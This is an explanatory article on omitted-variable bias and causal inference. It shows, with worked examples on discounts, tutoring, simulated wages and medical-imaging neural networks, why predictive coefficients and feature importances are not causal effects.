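# Omitted-variable bias and why a predictive model's feature importances are not causal effects

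## Prediction, causal effects and causal graphs

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to estimate an outcome, such as a borrower's chance of default or a patient's chance of dying within the year. Once an analyst has fitted a model to past cases, people usually want to know which features matter. The software reports coefficients or feature importances, which measure how much the model or its accuracy depends on each feature. These numbers may not show what drives the outcome. One reason is that a relevant variable may be missing from the data, which shifts the numbers for the variables that remain. Statisticians call this shift omitted-variable bias. The numbers can also mislead when no variable is missing, because a good prediction of an outcome and the effect of changing a feature are different quantities.

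### What a predictive model estimates

Write Y for the outcome and X for the features. The rule with the smallest possible average squared error is the conditional expectation, E[Y|X]: the average of Y among all cases with the same feature values. For a yes-or-no outcome coded 1 and 0, this is a probability. The reason is a short piece of algebra, which Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, use to justify flexible regression. Let g(X) stand for E[Y|X] and m(X) for any other rule. Then

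E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(Y − g(X))²] + E[(g(X) − m(X))²].

The first term on the right is the variation in Y that X leaves unexplained, and no choice of m changes it. The second term is zero only when m and g agree. More data and better methods therefore bring a model closer to g. The derivation does not involve causes, and g describes which values of X and Y occur together.

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings rain, so the needle is a good predictor of rain, but pushing it to "dry" by hand does not affect whether it rains.

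The mistake is easier to make with prices. Chernozhukov and colleagues collected data on 9,212 toy cars on Amazon.com and regressed a stand-in for sales (the negative log of each car's sales rank) on the log of its price. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was −0.008 to 0.050, so more expensive cars sold about as well as cheap ones, perhaps slightly better. This describes the cars on sale fairly, but it would mislead a seller who wants to raise a price, because a famous brand or a character from a television show can increase both price and sales. When they used AI methods to adjust for text data about the cars, the interval became −0.21 to −0.13.

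### Two definitions of a causal effect

The treatment is the feature whose effect is in question. For now, it is a discount that a customer either gets (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). Each customer has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what the customer would do with the discount, and Y(0), what the same customer would do without it. The causal effect for that customer is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, so analysts usually estimate an average over many customers, the average treatment effect E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

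The data offer a different contrast, E[Y|X=1] − E[Y|X=0]. Adding and subtracting E[Y(0)|X=1] splits it in two:

E[Y|X=1] − E[Y|X=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X=1] + (E[Y(0)|X=1] − E[Y(0)|X=0]).

The first part is the average causal effect on the people who got the treatment. The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups even if nobody had got the treatment. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, the groups are alike on average and the bracket is zero, which is why randomised experiments are trusted for estimating causal effects.

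Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defines the effect by intervention instead. He models the world as a list of equations, one for each variable, that determine its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x, where x is a chosen value, and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl wrote this as set(X = x); the usual notation now is do(X=x). The average outcome in the altered system is E[Y|do(X=x)], which equals E[Y(x)]. For the barometer, do(needle = dry) removes the equation that ties the needle to air pressure. The needle doesn't appear in the equation for rain, so the chance of rain stays the same.

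A small example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The scenario comes from *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues on the documentation site of a popular tool for explaining models, but the numbers are invented. A company wants to know which subscribers will renew, and its sales staff tend to offer large discounts to customers who seem uninterested. The company has 1,000 customers, half with a high need for the product and half with a low need.

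| Customers | Renewals without discount | Renewals with discount | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | +10 points |
| Low need | 30 of 100 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | +10 points |
| All, as observed | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | −20 points |
| All, if the company set the discount | 55% | 65% | +10 points |

The third row is E[Y|X=x] and the last is E[Y|do(X=x)]. Both are weighted averages of the same rates for high-need and low-need customers, and only the weights differ. With Z for need,

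E[Y|X=x] = Σ E[Y|X=x, Z=z] P(Z=z|X=x)

E[Y|do(X=x)] = Σ E[Y|X=x, Z=z] P(Z=z),

where each sum runs over the values of z. Among customers with a discount, only a fifth have a high need, which gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If everybody got a discount, half would have a high need, and the answer would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

Someone in finance who uses the 70% and 50% will forecast revenue well, as long as the sales staff carry on as before. A manager who treats the same figures as causal effects will abolish discounts and expect 70% of customers to renew. Instead, 55% will renew, down from 60% now.

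### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In the example, comparing customers with equal need gave the right answer. Holding a third variable fixed in this way is not always right, and causal graphs help analysts tell when it is. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The assumptions are mostly in the arrows that the analyst leaves out, since leaving one out means claiming that there is no direct effect.

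Need is a confounder because it causes both the discount and the renewal (X ← Z → Y). A confounder produces an association between X and Y even if neither affects the other, and holding it fixed removes that association. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, and Chernozhukov and colleagues suspect that national wealth causes both. If they are right, equally rich countries would show little or no association between the two.

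The advice reverses if X causes Z instead of Z causing X. In X → Z → Y, Z is a mediator, a step on the way from cause to effect. For example, smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight, and low birth weight endangers the infant. Comparing only babies of equal weight leaves out any harm smoking does by lowering birth weight. If smoking adds one unit of risk directly and one through birth weight, the total effect is two units, but an analysis that holds weight fixed will find only one.

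A collider is a variable that two others cause (X → Z ← Y). If X and Y are not associated to begin with, holding Z fixed creates an association between them. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of Hollywood in which talent T and friendliness B are independent and both increase fame C. In the model, C = T + B + noise, where T, B and the noise are independent standard normal variables. In the whole population, friendliness carries no information about talent. Among equally famous people, however, the less friendly ones tend to be more talented, because something other than friendliness must have made them famous. Since C − B is the sum of talent and noise, which have equal variance, the best guess at a person's talent is (C − B)/2. At a fixed level of fame, each extra unit of friendliness therefore lowers the guess by half a unit.

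This also happens when fame is left out of the model, if the sample contains only people with above-average fame. The slope is then about −1/4. In an introduction to causal graphs, Rohrer likewise counts unrepresentative samples among the subtler forms of harmful control.

One variable can play more than one causal role. A US study from 1991 found that smokers' babies died more often than other babies overall, but less often among babies of low birth weight. Suppose other risks, U, also cause both low birth weight and death. Birth weight is then both a mediator for smoking and a collider between smoking and U. Among underweight babies, those of non-smokers are more likely to have one of these other risks, which may be worse than smoking. In the linear version that Chernozhukov and colleagues work through, the true total effect of smoking is 2, and the coefficient with birth weight held fixed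 is 1 − κ/2, where κ is the direct effect of U on death. With κ = 4 the coefficient is −1, so smoking appears to protect infants.

An analyst can apply Pearl's back-door criterion to the graph to decide which variables to hold fixed. A back-door path is any path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X, and any association it carries is not an effect of X. A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything it causes, directly or indirectly. The set is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X affects. The second formula under the table then gives the effect, with the set in place of Z.

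The criterion does not require measuring every common cause, because the analyst can block a path anywhere along its length. It also shows when adjusting for one variable makes it necessary to adjust for another. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a single variable causes both treatment and outcome, so the analyst must adjust for it. But it is also a collider on another path, and adjusting for it opens that path, so the analyst must adjust for a further variable to close the path again. As *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) points out, the criterion cannot be satisfied when the only variable that could block a path was not recorded.

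### What it takes to identify an effect

An effect is identified if it can be calculated from the distribution of the observed data under stated assumptions, so with unlimited data it would be known exactly. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual assumptions using a case from the travel site Booking.com. The treatment is whether a customer books an extra, such as a taxi transfer, along with a room. The outcome is the number of further rooms the customer books in the next six months. An experiment was not an option because it would have meant forcing extras on customers who might not want them.

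Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among customers with the same measured controls Z, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). The controls should include the purpose of the trip, because business travellers may be more likely to book a taxi and may also travel more. Overlap, 0 < P(X=1|Z) < 1, requires every kind of customer to include some who book the extra and some who do not. If all business travellers took the taxi, there would be no business travellers without one to compare them with. Consistency, Y = Y(X), means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the customer actually had. This rules out hidden versions of the treatment. If "an extra" is sometimes a taxi and sometimes a week's car hire, Y(1) is not well defined. It also rules out one customer's treatment affecting another customer's outcome.

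Together these assumptions turn a quantity nobody can observe into one that anybody with the data can compute:

E[Y(x)] = Σ E[Y(x)|Z=z] P(Z=z)

= Σ E[Y(x)|X=x, Z=z] P(Z=z)

= Σ E[Y|X=x, Z=z] P(Z=z).

The first line only averages over the controls. Unconfoundedness permits the step to the second, and overlap ensures that there are customers with X=x at each z. Consistency gives the third, which is the back-door formula again. (Much of the literature, Bach and colleagues included, writes D for the treatment and X for the controls.)

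An analyst can check overlap in the data by counting treated and untreated customers of each kind, but cannot check unconfoundedness from the data. Suppose the company in the table had never recorded need. Its records would show only that 70% of the 500 customers without a discount renewed, and 50% of the 500 with one. Need may confound the comparison, and discounts may raise renewals by 10 points. Or the staff may have handed out discounts by lot, and discounts may put people off, lowering renewals by 20 points. The records would be identical in either case, and adding a million more customers would not help distinguish between them. Constructing pairs like this is Pearl's standard way of proving that an effect is not identified.

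Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore call the assumption "fundamentally untestable". At Booking.com, customer loyalty could lead people both to buy extras and to come back, and the measured controls may not capture it. A predictive model, by contrast, can be tested on cases held back from the fitting, and it would pass that test whichever account of the discounts is true.

### Prediction tasks and causal tasks

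Philosophers of science argued for decades over whether explaining and predicting are the same activity. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) brought the distinction into everyday statistical practice, where it affects the choice of model as well as its interpretation. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias and the variance that comes from estimating on a limited sample. Someone testing a causal theory wants to eliminate bias, while someone predicting will accept it if variance falls by more than squared bias rises. A model that is wrong about the mechanism can therefore predict better than the right one.

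*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two coefficients, one estimated at 1 ± 0.001 and the other at 4 ± 10. For prediction, it makes sense to shrink the noisy one, possibly to zero, but shrinking it is not evidence that the variable has no effect.

Prediction and explanation also call for different choices of variables. According to Shmueli, predictors should be chosen for the strength of their association with the outcome, the quality of their data and their availability when the prediction is due, regardless of their causal role. That role matters a great deal for explanation. For example, a study of whether health insurance leads people to see doctors more often will misestimate the effect if it leaves out how healthy they are.

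Kleinberg and colleagues start from the decision. One official facing a drought considers paying for a rain dance; another person sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella. Let π be the payoff, which depends on the action X₀ and on the outcome Y, here rain. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

An umbrella does not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the first term remains. The size of that term depends on whether it will rain, so one needs only a forecast. A rain dance is useful only if it causes rain, so its value depends on the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀.

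Their real-world example is hip and knee replacement, a painful operation that makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. In a sample of Medicare records, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. A model with 3,305 variables ranked patients by risk, and about 24% of the riskiest tenth died in that period. They estimate by simulation that giving those operations to other eligible patients would prevent 10,512 futile procedures a year across Medicare.

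The authors didn't have to estimate a causal effect for this, but they needed causal judgements to know that they could do without one. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also had to consider whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain, which they could check only indirectly, by comparing things like earlier visits to a doctor for joint pain.

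An accurate forecast can do harm when the action based on it affects the outcome. Suppose a hospital withholds a treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, and the treatment would have helped them. Those patients then do badly, which makes the model look highly accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* treats using such a model to guide care as an intervention in its own right, and argues that hospitals should judge it by its effects on treatment decisions and patients.

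## Omitted-variable bias in linear regression

In the discount example, discounts raised renewals by 10 points, yet customers with a discount renewed 20 points less often than the others. The 30-point difference between the effect and the observed gap is omitted-variable bias. Linear regression predicts the outcome with a weighted sum of the features, using the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the average squared error. A short formula gives the exact bias for this kind of model.

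### The formula and its signs

Let X be the treatment and U the variable missing from the data, and measure every variable from its mean so that no intercepts are needed. The long model, which would include U, is

Y = βX + γU + e.

The short model has X alone. A third regression describes how the omitted variable goes with the treatment:

U = δX + v.

A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features in the model. So e is uncorrelated with X and U, and v is uncorrelated with X. Now substitute for U in the long model:

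Y = βX + γ(δX + v) + e

= (β + γδ)X + (γv + e).

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X because v and e both are. Only the least-squares fit has a residual uncorrelated with X, so the second line is the short model and its coefficient is β + γδ. The bias is γδ, the omitted variable's coefficient in the long model times its slope when regressed on the treatment. Ding (2024) gives this proof in *Linear Model and Extensions* and traces the formula to the statistician William Cochran, who credited R. A. Fisher. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds in any data set, regardless of how the variables are causally related.

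In the discount example, the renewal rate is 50 percentage points higher for high-need customers than for low-need customers given the same offer. The share of high-need customers is 60 points lower among customers with a discount than among those without one. The short coefficient is therefore 10 + 50 × (−0.6) = −20 points.

The direction of the bias depends only on the two signs, a rule that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes as sign(γ) × sign(δ):

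| | U is higher when X is higher (δ > 0) | U is lower when X is higher (δ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| U goes with a higher outcome (γ > 0) | Short coefficient too high | Short coefficient too low |
| U goes with a lower outcome (γ < 0) | Short coefficient too low | Short coefficient too high |

"Too low" means further down the number line, so a positive effect can shrink to nothing or come out negative. Suppose an hour of tutoring adds one point to a test score (β = 1), and each test a pupil has failed before goes with a score three points lower (γ = −3). Pupils who get more tutoring tend to have failed more often, by half a test per hour (δ = 0.5). The short coefficient is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. Four invented pupils are enough to reproduce this:

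| Pupil | Hours of tutoring (X) | Earlier failed tests (U) | Score (20 + X − 3U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The two tutored pupils average 16 points and the other two average 17, a drop of half a point per hour of tutoring. Anyone who sees only the hours and the scores will think that tutoring lowers scores.

### Models with other controls

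Most models already contain some controls, Z. Regressing X on Z leaves a residual, X̃, which is the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, also known as partialling out, the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z equals the slope of Y on X̃ alone. The analyst can also residualise Y in the same way, but Ding points out that only the step for X is essential.

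To get the bias, write the long model as Y = βX + θZ + γU + e and take the covariance of each term with X̃:

Cov(Y, X̃) = β Cov(X, X̃) + θ Cov(Z, X̃) + γ Cov(U, X̃) + Cov(e, X̃)

= β Var(X̃) + γ Cov(U, X̃).

The term in Z is zero because X̃, the residual from regressing X on Z, is uncorrelated with Z. The term in e is zero because e is uncorrelated with both X and Z. Dividing by Var(X̃) gives β + γδ again, but δ is now Cov(U, X̃)/Var(X̃), the coefficient of X in a regression of U on X and Z. An omitted variable therefore biases the estimate only to the extent that it is still correlated with the treatment after adjustment for the controls. If company size were recorded and predicted need well, controlling for it would greatly reduce the bias that omitting need causes in the estimated effect of discounts.

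The same argument applies to every feature in the short model. Omitting U shifts each feature's coefficient by γ times that feature's coefficient in the regression of U on all the included features. A feature that is uncorrelated with U can still have a biased coefficient if it is related to U once the other features are held fixed.

Economists often describe the coefficient on X as the effect of X with the controls held constant. Ding warns against taking this too literally, because the linear algebra behind a regression does not actually hold any variable constant.

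### A simulated wage example

*Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates the wages of 10,000 people using known coefficients. Each person's ability, work experience and parent's hourly wage are drawn independently. A person gets a college degree if 9 × ability + 0.02 × parent's wage + random noise is above 0.7. The person's hourly wage is the sum of four contributions and additional random noise: 2.0 for a degree, 5.0 per unit of ability, 0.2 per year of experience and 1.0 per unit of the parent's wage.

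A linear regression on all four features recovers these coefficients. On people held back from the fitting, its R², the share of the variation in wages that it explains, is 0.975. Without ability, R² is 0.968, and the degree coefficient is too large. The equations in the code imply these values for a very large sample:

| Feature | True coefficient | Coefficient without ability |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 2.0 | about 2.97 |
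| Parent's hourly wage | 1.0 | about 0.996 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Graduates have about 0.195 more ability than non-graduates whose parents earn the same, so the bias is 5 × 0.195, or about 0.97. The coefficient on the parent's wage also shifts slightly, even though the code draws ability and parental wage independently, because both help a person get a degree, which makes the degree a collider. Among graduates, those with lower-earning parents tend to have slightly more ability, so the coefficient on the parent's wage has a small negative bias. Experience doesn't affect who gets a degree, and its coefficient doesn't change.

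More data would not remove the bias. With the 8,000 people used for fitting, the 95% confidence interval for the degree coefficient extends about 0.05 either side of a value near 3, so it excludes 2. With 800,000 people, the interval would be ten times narrower and still lie near 3. Basu (2018), in *When Can We Determine the Direction of Omitted Variable Bias*, accordingly defines the bias as the error that remains in an unlimited sample.

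Predictive accuracy also does little to reveal the bias. Leaving out ability lowers R² by only 0.007 but inflates the degree coefficient by almost half. Leaving out experience instead would lower R² to about 0.89 without biasing the remaining coefficients.

### Omitted variables that are not confounders

In the simulation, ability is a confounder, so the long model is the right one. The formula also applies when the omitted variable has some other role, but then γδ may not be an error.

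If δ is zero, meaning that U is uncorrelated with the treatment X, omitting U does not change the coefficient of X, however strongly U affects the outcome. Random assignment makes every other cause of the outcome uncorrelated with the treatment, apart from chance imbalances. (In logistic models, omitting U can change the coefficient even then.) U can be uncorrelated with X even when X depends on it. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where X = U² and Y = βX + U, with U a standard normal variable. U is a confounder because it completely determines X and also affects Y. But large values of U² are as likely to come from negative values of U as from positive ones, so U and X are uncorrelated and omitting U causes no bias.

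If U is a mediator, like birth weight in the smoking example, then γδ is the part of the effect that passes through U. The short coefficient includes this part, so it gives the total effect, which a doctor advising a pregnant smoker would want to know.

When the added variable is a collider, the long model is biased. In the Hollywood example, a regression of talent on friendliness and fame has coefficients of −1/2 and 1/2. Each unit of friendliness adds one unit of fame, so δ is 1 and the short coefficient is −1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0. The true effect is also zero, so adding fame to the short model would introduce an error.

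The formula gives the difference between the short and long coefficients, and only causal assumptions can establish which of them, if either, is the causal effect. The long coefficient is a causal effect if the controls and U together are a sufficient adjustment set and the linear form is correct. This is true in the wage simulation because the code contains no other common cause of degrees and wages. With real data, an analyst who added a measure of ability could still be missing motivation or health, and the new model would then be the short model relative to one that included them.

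Even a sufficient set of controls justifies a causal interpretation only of the treatment's coefficient. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022), researchers usually expect their controls to be correlated with omitted variables, and hope only that the treatment is not, after adjusting for the controls. The controls' coefficients may then be biased even if the treatment's is not, so a whole table of coefficients can't safely be read as a list of causal effects.

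### Several omitted variables

If M variables are missing, the bias is a sum with one term for each:

γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + … + γ_Mδ_M.

The table of signs is much less useful when several variables are omitted. Labour economists have long argued that the estimated return to schooling is too high because able people get more schooling and also earn more. This conclusion follows if ability is the only omitted variable. Basu objects that if motivation, neighbourhood and family income are also missing, the bias terms may have different signs, and the total depends on their sizes, which nobody knows. If the signs were random, the chance that all the terms agree would be 1 in 512 for ten omitted variables. Signs aren't random, and a researcher may have good reasons for some of them, but an argument about the direction of the total bias has to cover every term that might be large.

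It also follows that adding a relevant control can make an estimate worse. Suppose a degree coefficient has a bias of +1.0 from ability and −0.8 from a taste for low-paid work that is independent of ability, for a total of +0.2. Controlling for ability leaves only the negative bias, which is at least 0.8 in size. The political scientist Kevin Clarke made this point in *The Phantom Menace* (2005). Lenz and Sahn (2020), in *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and without Transparency*, quote him as saying that a further control may increase or decrease the bias, and that we cannot know for sure which it will do in a particular case. Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, find that the conditions under which a control increases bias are not rare in actual data. They also conclude that sensitivity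 analysis, which bounds the bias under assumptions about how strong an omitted variable could be, does not protect against this problem.

The words "at least" in the example are there because a control can also enlarge the bias that remains, which the literature calls bias amplification. It is easiest to see with an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but is linked to the outcome in no other way. A scholarship lottery, for example, might affect who gets a degree and have no other connection with wages. Let all variables have variance 1, and let

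X = aZ + bU + noise,

where Z is the instrument and U an omitted confounder independent of it. Without Z in the model, δ is b and the bias is γb. With Z in the model, partialling out gives X̃ = X − aZ. This has a variance of only 1 − a², but its covariance with U is still b. The bias becomes

γb / (1 − a²).

With b = 0.4, γ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, controlling for the lottery result raises the bias from 0.20 to 0.56. The lottery accounted for a lot of harmless variation in who got a degree. Among people with the same lottery result, that variation is gone, so a larger share of the remaining differences comes from ability. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives this formula and concludes that the best predictors of treatment are the most dangerous controls. He advises choosing controls for their link to the outcome, which conflicts with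 the common practice in applied work of adjusting for anything that predicts who gets treated.

Most real controls are partly confounders, so adding one removes the bias it causes but amplifies the bias from omitted confounders. In *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, Steiner and Kim (2016) calculate when adjustment increases the total bias, assuming that the observed and omitted confounders are uncorrelated and bias the estimate in the same direction. If the observed confounder is very closely tied to the treatment (a = 0.9), adjusting for it increases the total bias once the omitted one contributes about a quarter as much bias. If the tie is weak (a = 0.1), the omitted one would have to contribute about a hundred times as much. Amplification is therefore unlikely to outweigh the benefit of adjustment unless the observed confounder nearly determines the treatment. Adjustment is riskier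 when the two biases have opposite signs, because it always increases the total bias if the omitted confounder's bias is more than half the size of the observed one's.

A badly measured confounder is in effect partly omitted. Suppose a = 0.5 and the confounder is measured by a test with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variance in the test scores is noise. By Steiner and Kim's formula, adjusting for the scores leaves about 57% of the confounder's bias, even if no other confounder is omitted.

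Lenz and Sahn re-ran the main analysis of 64 articles from the *American Journal of Political Science* with and without controls. The controls made the key coefficient larger in 53% of the articles and changed its sign in 6%. Because the true effects are unknown, these changes can't show whether the bias went up or down. But they are evidence against the assumption that controls mostly shrink an inflated estimate.

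None of this justifies leaving out a known confounder. To prefer the shorter model, an analyst would have to believe that the biases happen to cancel, which requires knowing the size of the bias from an unmeasured variable. Precision can also be a reason to add a control. Vance and Ritter (2012), in *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, recommend including relevant variables that are only weakly correlated with the treatment, because they can reduce the variance of its coefficient. Clarke (2012), in *More Phantom Than Menace*, replies that standard errors are unlikely to fall and that the trade-offs are too large. The wage simulation supports Vance and Ritter, at least for a variable like experience. Adding experience to the other three features cuts the standard error of the degree coefficient by more than half without adding bias.

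### The short coefficient as a prediction

For someone who only wants to predict Y and cannot observe U, there is nothing to correct. Take any rule that predicts Y as bX, with the variables again measured from their means. Because γv + e is uncorrelated with X, the rule's average squared error is

E[(Y − bX)²] = E[(γv + e)²] + (β + γδ − b)² Var(X).

Only the second term depends on b, and it is zero when b = β + γδ. The short coefficient therefore gives the best linear prediction from X when U is unavailable. It is the sum of X's own effect, β, and γδ, which comes from using X to predict U.

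For the four pupils, the slope of −0.5 predicts a score of 17 without tutoring and 16 with two hours. Every prediction is off by 3 points, so the average squared error is 9. Using the true effect of +1 as the slope, with the best intercept for it, raises that error to 11.25. The biased slope is therefore better for a teacher guessing a pupil's score from the hours alone, but a parent deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs the true effect.

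Likewise, a lender who knows applicants' degrees, parents' wages and experience but not their ability should add about 2.97 to the predicted wage for a degree, even though a school-leaver can expect to gain only 2.0 from getting one. The lender's figure holds only while the relationship between ability and degrees stays the same. If colleges began admitting people by lottery, graduates would be no more able than anyone else, and δ would be zero. The wage gap between otherwise similar graduates and non-graduates would fall to 2.0, which is the unchanged effect of a degree, and the lender's old model would overstate the gap by about 1.0.

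## Omitted variables in logistic models and neural networks

A neural network can fit curves and interactions that a linear regression misses, but it still has omitted-variable bias. The bias can be larger, because a flexible model can reconstruct the missing variable more accurately from the data it has. In logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficients can also change when the analyst leaves out a variable, even one unrelated to the treatment.

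### The bias in a flexible model

Until the part on logistic regression, Z stands for the omitted variable, such as a patient's age, and X can be anything from a single number to a brain scan. Suppose the expected outcome is a sum of two parts,

E[Y|X, Z] = b + f(X) + h(Z),

where b is a constant and f and h may have any shape, as long as each averages zero. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the best model without Z is then

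E[Y|X] = b + f(X) + E[h(Z)|X].

The proof starts from the best model, E[Y|X], which is the average of E[Y|X, Z] over the values of Z that occur with a given X. Averaging leaves b and f(X) unchanged and replaces h(Z) with E[h(Z)|X].

The last term is the bias. If h(Z) = γZ and E[Z|X] = δX, it equals γδX, as in the linear formula. The bias is zero if X carries no information about Z. Otherwise the model adds the part of Z's effect that X can predict to X's own effect. The variance of the bias term is R² times the variance of h(Z), where R² is the share of the variation in h(Z) that X can explain.

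A model that omits a variable can attribute a large share of that variable's effect to a medical image. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) found that a linear model could explain 85% of the variation in patients' ages from the features one neural network extracts from their chest X-rays. If age raised the risk of a disease linearly, for reasons the X-ray didn't show, a model without age would attribute at least 85% of the variance of that effect to the image.

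Omitting a variable can also bias a flexible model when it wouldn't bias a linear one. Let X be a standard normal variable and Z = X² − 1. The slope of Z on X is zero, so omitting Z doesn't change the coefficient of X in a linear regression. But E[Z|X] is X² − 1, so a network would learn all of Z's effect as a curve in X. More data can make this worse. In one simulation, Pfeuffer and colleagues used a network to estimate an image's effect on an outcome. Z had a wave-shaped effect on the same outcome, but they controlled for it only with a straight line. The bias in the image's estimated effect grew with the number of training images, because the network got better at inferring the rest of Z's effect from the image.

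### Shortcut learning

In machine learning, shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a cue that correlates with the outcome in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to detect. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions, so a classifier can do well by finding the marks. Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that shortcut learning is omitted-variable bias. Their main example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is related to sex through social factors, and sex can be detected from a scan, so the network will assign a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one with no changes related to alcohol.

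The omitted variable doesn't have to cause the outcome. Müller and Berens (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, 2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They chose the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. Being male doesn't cause the fluid, but in these data the odds of fluid were 19 to 1 for men and 1 to 19 for women. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of fluid are the evidence in the image plus the log odds for the patient's sex, and the second term corresponds to h(Z).

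Müller and Berens measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard network scored 0.79 on the ordinary test images but only 0.46 on images where they had reversed the link between sex and fluid. When they repeated the under-represented combinations of sex and fluid during training until the link was gone, the network scored 0.84 on the reversed images.

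They had built an extreme correlation into the data, but Sharma's results suggest that medical models also pick up the milder ones that occur naturally. Sharma used a linear method to remove as much information about age and sex as it could from the features of several networks, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left. AUC fell in all 12 combinations of network and disease. It could have fallen because ageing and the disease change the image in similar ways, so that removing age also removed real signs of disease. To check this, Sharma repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of similar age, and also of the same sex where there were enough patients. The loss almost disappeared, so the classifiers had used age and sex mostly because these predicted the diagnosis in the data. The test can miss effects below about 0.005 AUC, and one of the data sets had only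 79 pairs.

As in the wage simulation, the bias is hard to detect from accuracy. When Sharma trained a retinal network further on 420 eyes, its AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

### Why removing the correlation afterwards usually fails

A common response is to train the network as usual and then remove any correlation between its predictions and Z. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a scan shows two things: D, a disease marker unrelated to age, and W, a harmless sign of ageing. Let W = Z + noise, where age Z and the noise both have variance 1, and let

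Y = D + Z + e.

The best estimate of age from the scan is W/2, so the best model without age predicts D + W/2. Regressing its predictions on age and keeping the residual gives D + (W − Z)/2. The residual is uncorrelated with age, as intended, but a patient whose scan looks old for their age still gets a higher score, although W has no effect on the outcome. If the analyst had put age in the model, W would have had a coefficient of zero.

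The correction can also remove too much. If ageing shrinks the brain and shrinkage raises the risk of disease, then shrinkage is a mediator, and its effect belongs in f(X). Removing everything in the prediction that varies with age removes this effect too. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that predictions with no remaining dependence on Z are always at least as close to the residual effect, f(X) − E[f(X)|Z], as to f(X) itself. Someone concerned with fairness may want to exclude the effect Z has through X, but a doctor may not. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) also warns against strict invariance to age, because age carries clinically useful information.

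Correcting the predictions afterwards recovers the residual effect when Z is fully visible in the image, like a pen mark on the skin, but age and sex are usually only partly visible in a brain scan.

Other methods penalise the dependence during training, so that the network never uses Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this avoids the leftover bias, but the target is still the residual effect, which the network can recover only if the part to be removed can be computed from the image. Some of these methods predict well. On the reversed X-rays in Müller and Berens's benchmark, one that penalises an estimate of the information shared between features for fluid and features for sex scored 0.85, about the same as rebalancing the data. Two others scored only 0.49, and a fourth, which trains the network against a second network trained to detect sex, scored 0.64.

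It is also hard to be sure that Z is gone. After Sharma erased age from the features, linear models could no longer predict whether a patient was over 60. In one retinal data set, however, a small neural network still could, with an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before the erasure.

### Refitting the last layer with controls

Pfeuffer and colleagues' remedy is to include Z in the model, as an economist would. The earlier layers of a typical network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear regression that takes a weighted sum of them. The analyst trains the whole network on images alone, using part of the data, then discards the last layer's weights and uses the rest of the data to regress the outcome on the features and Z together. A ridge penalty, which shrinks the features' weights towards zero, keeps the estimates stable when there are thousands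 of features. In a procedure called cross-fitting, the analyst then swaps the roles of the parts of the data, repeats these steps and averages the resulting models.

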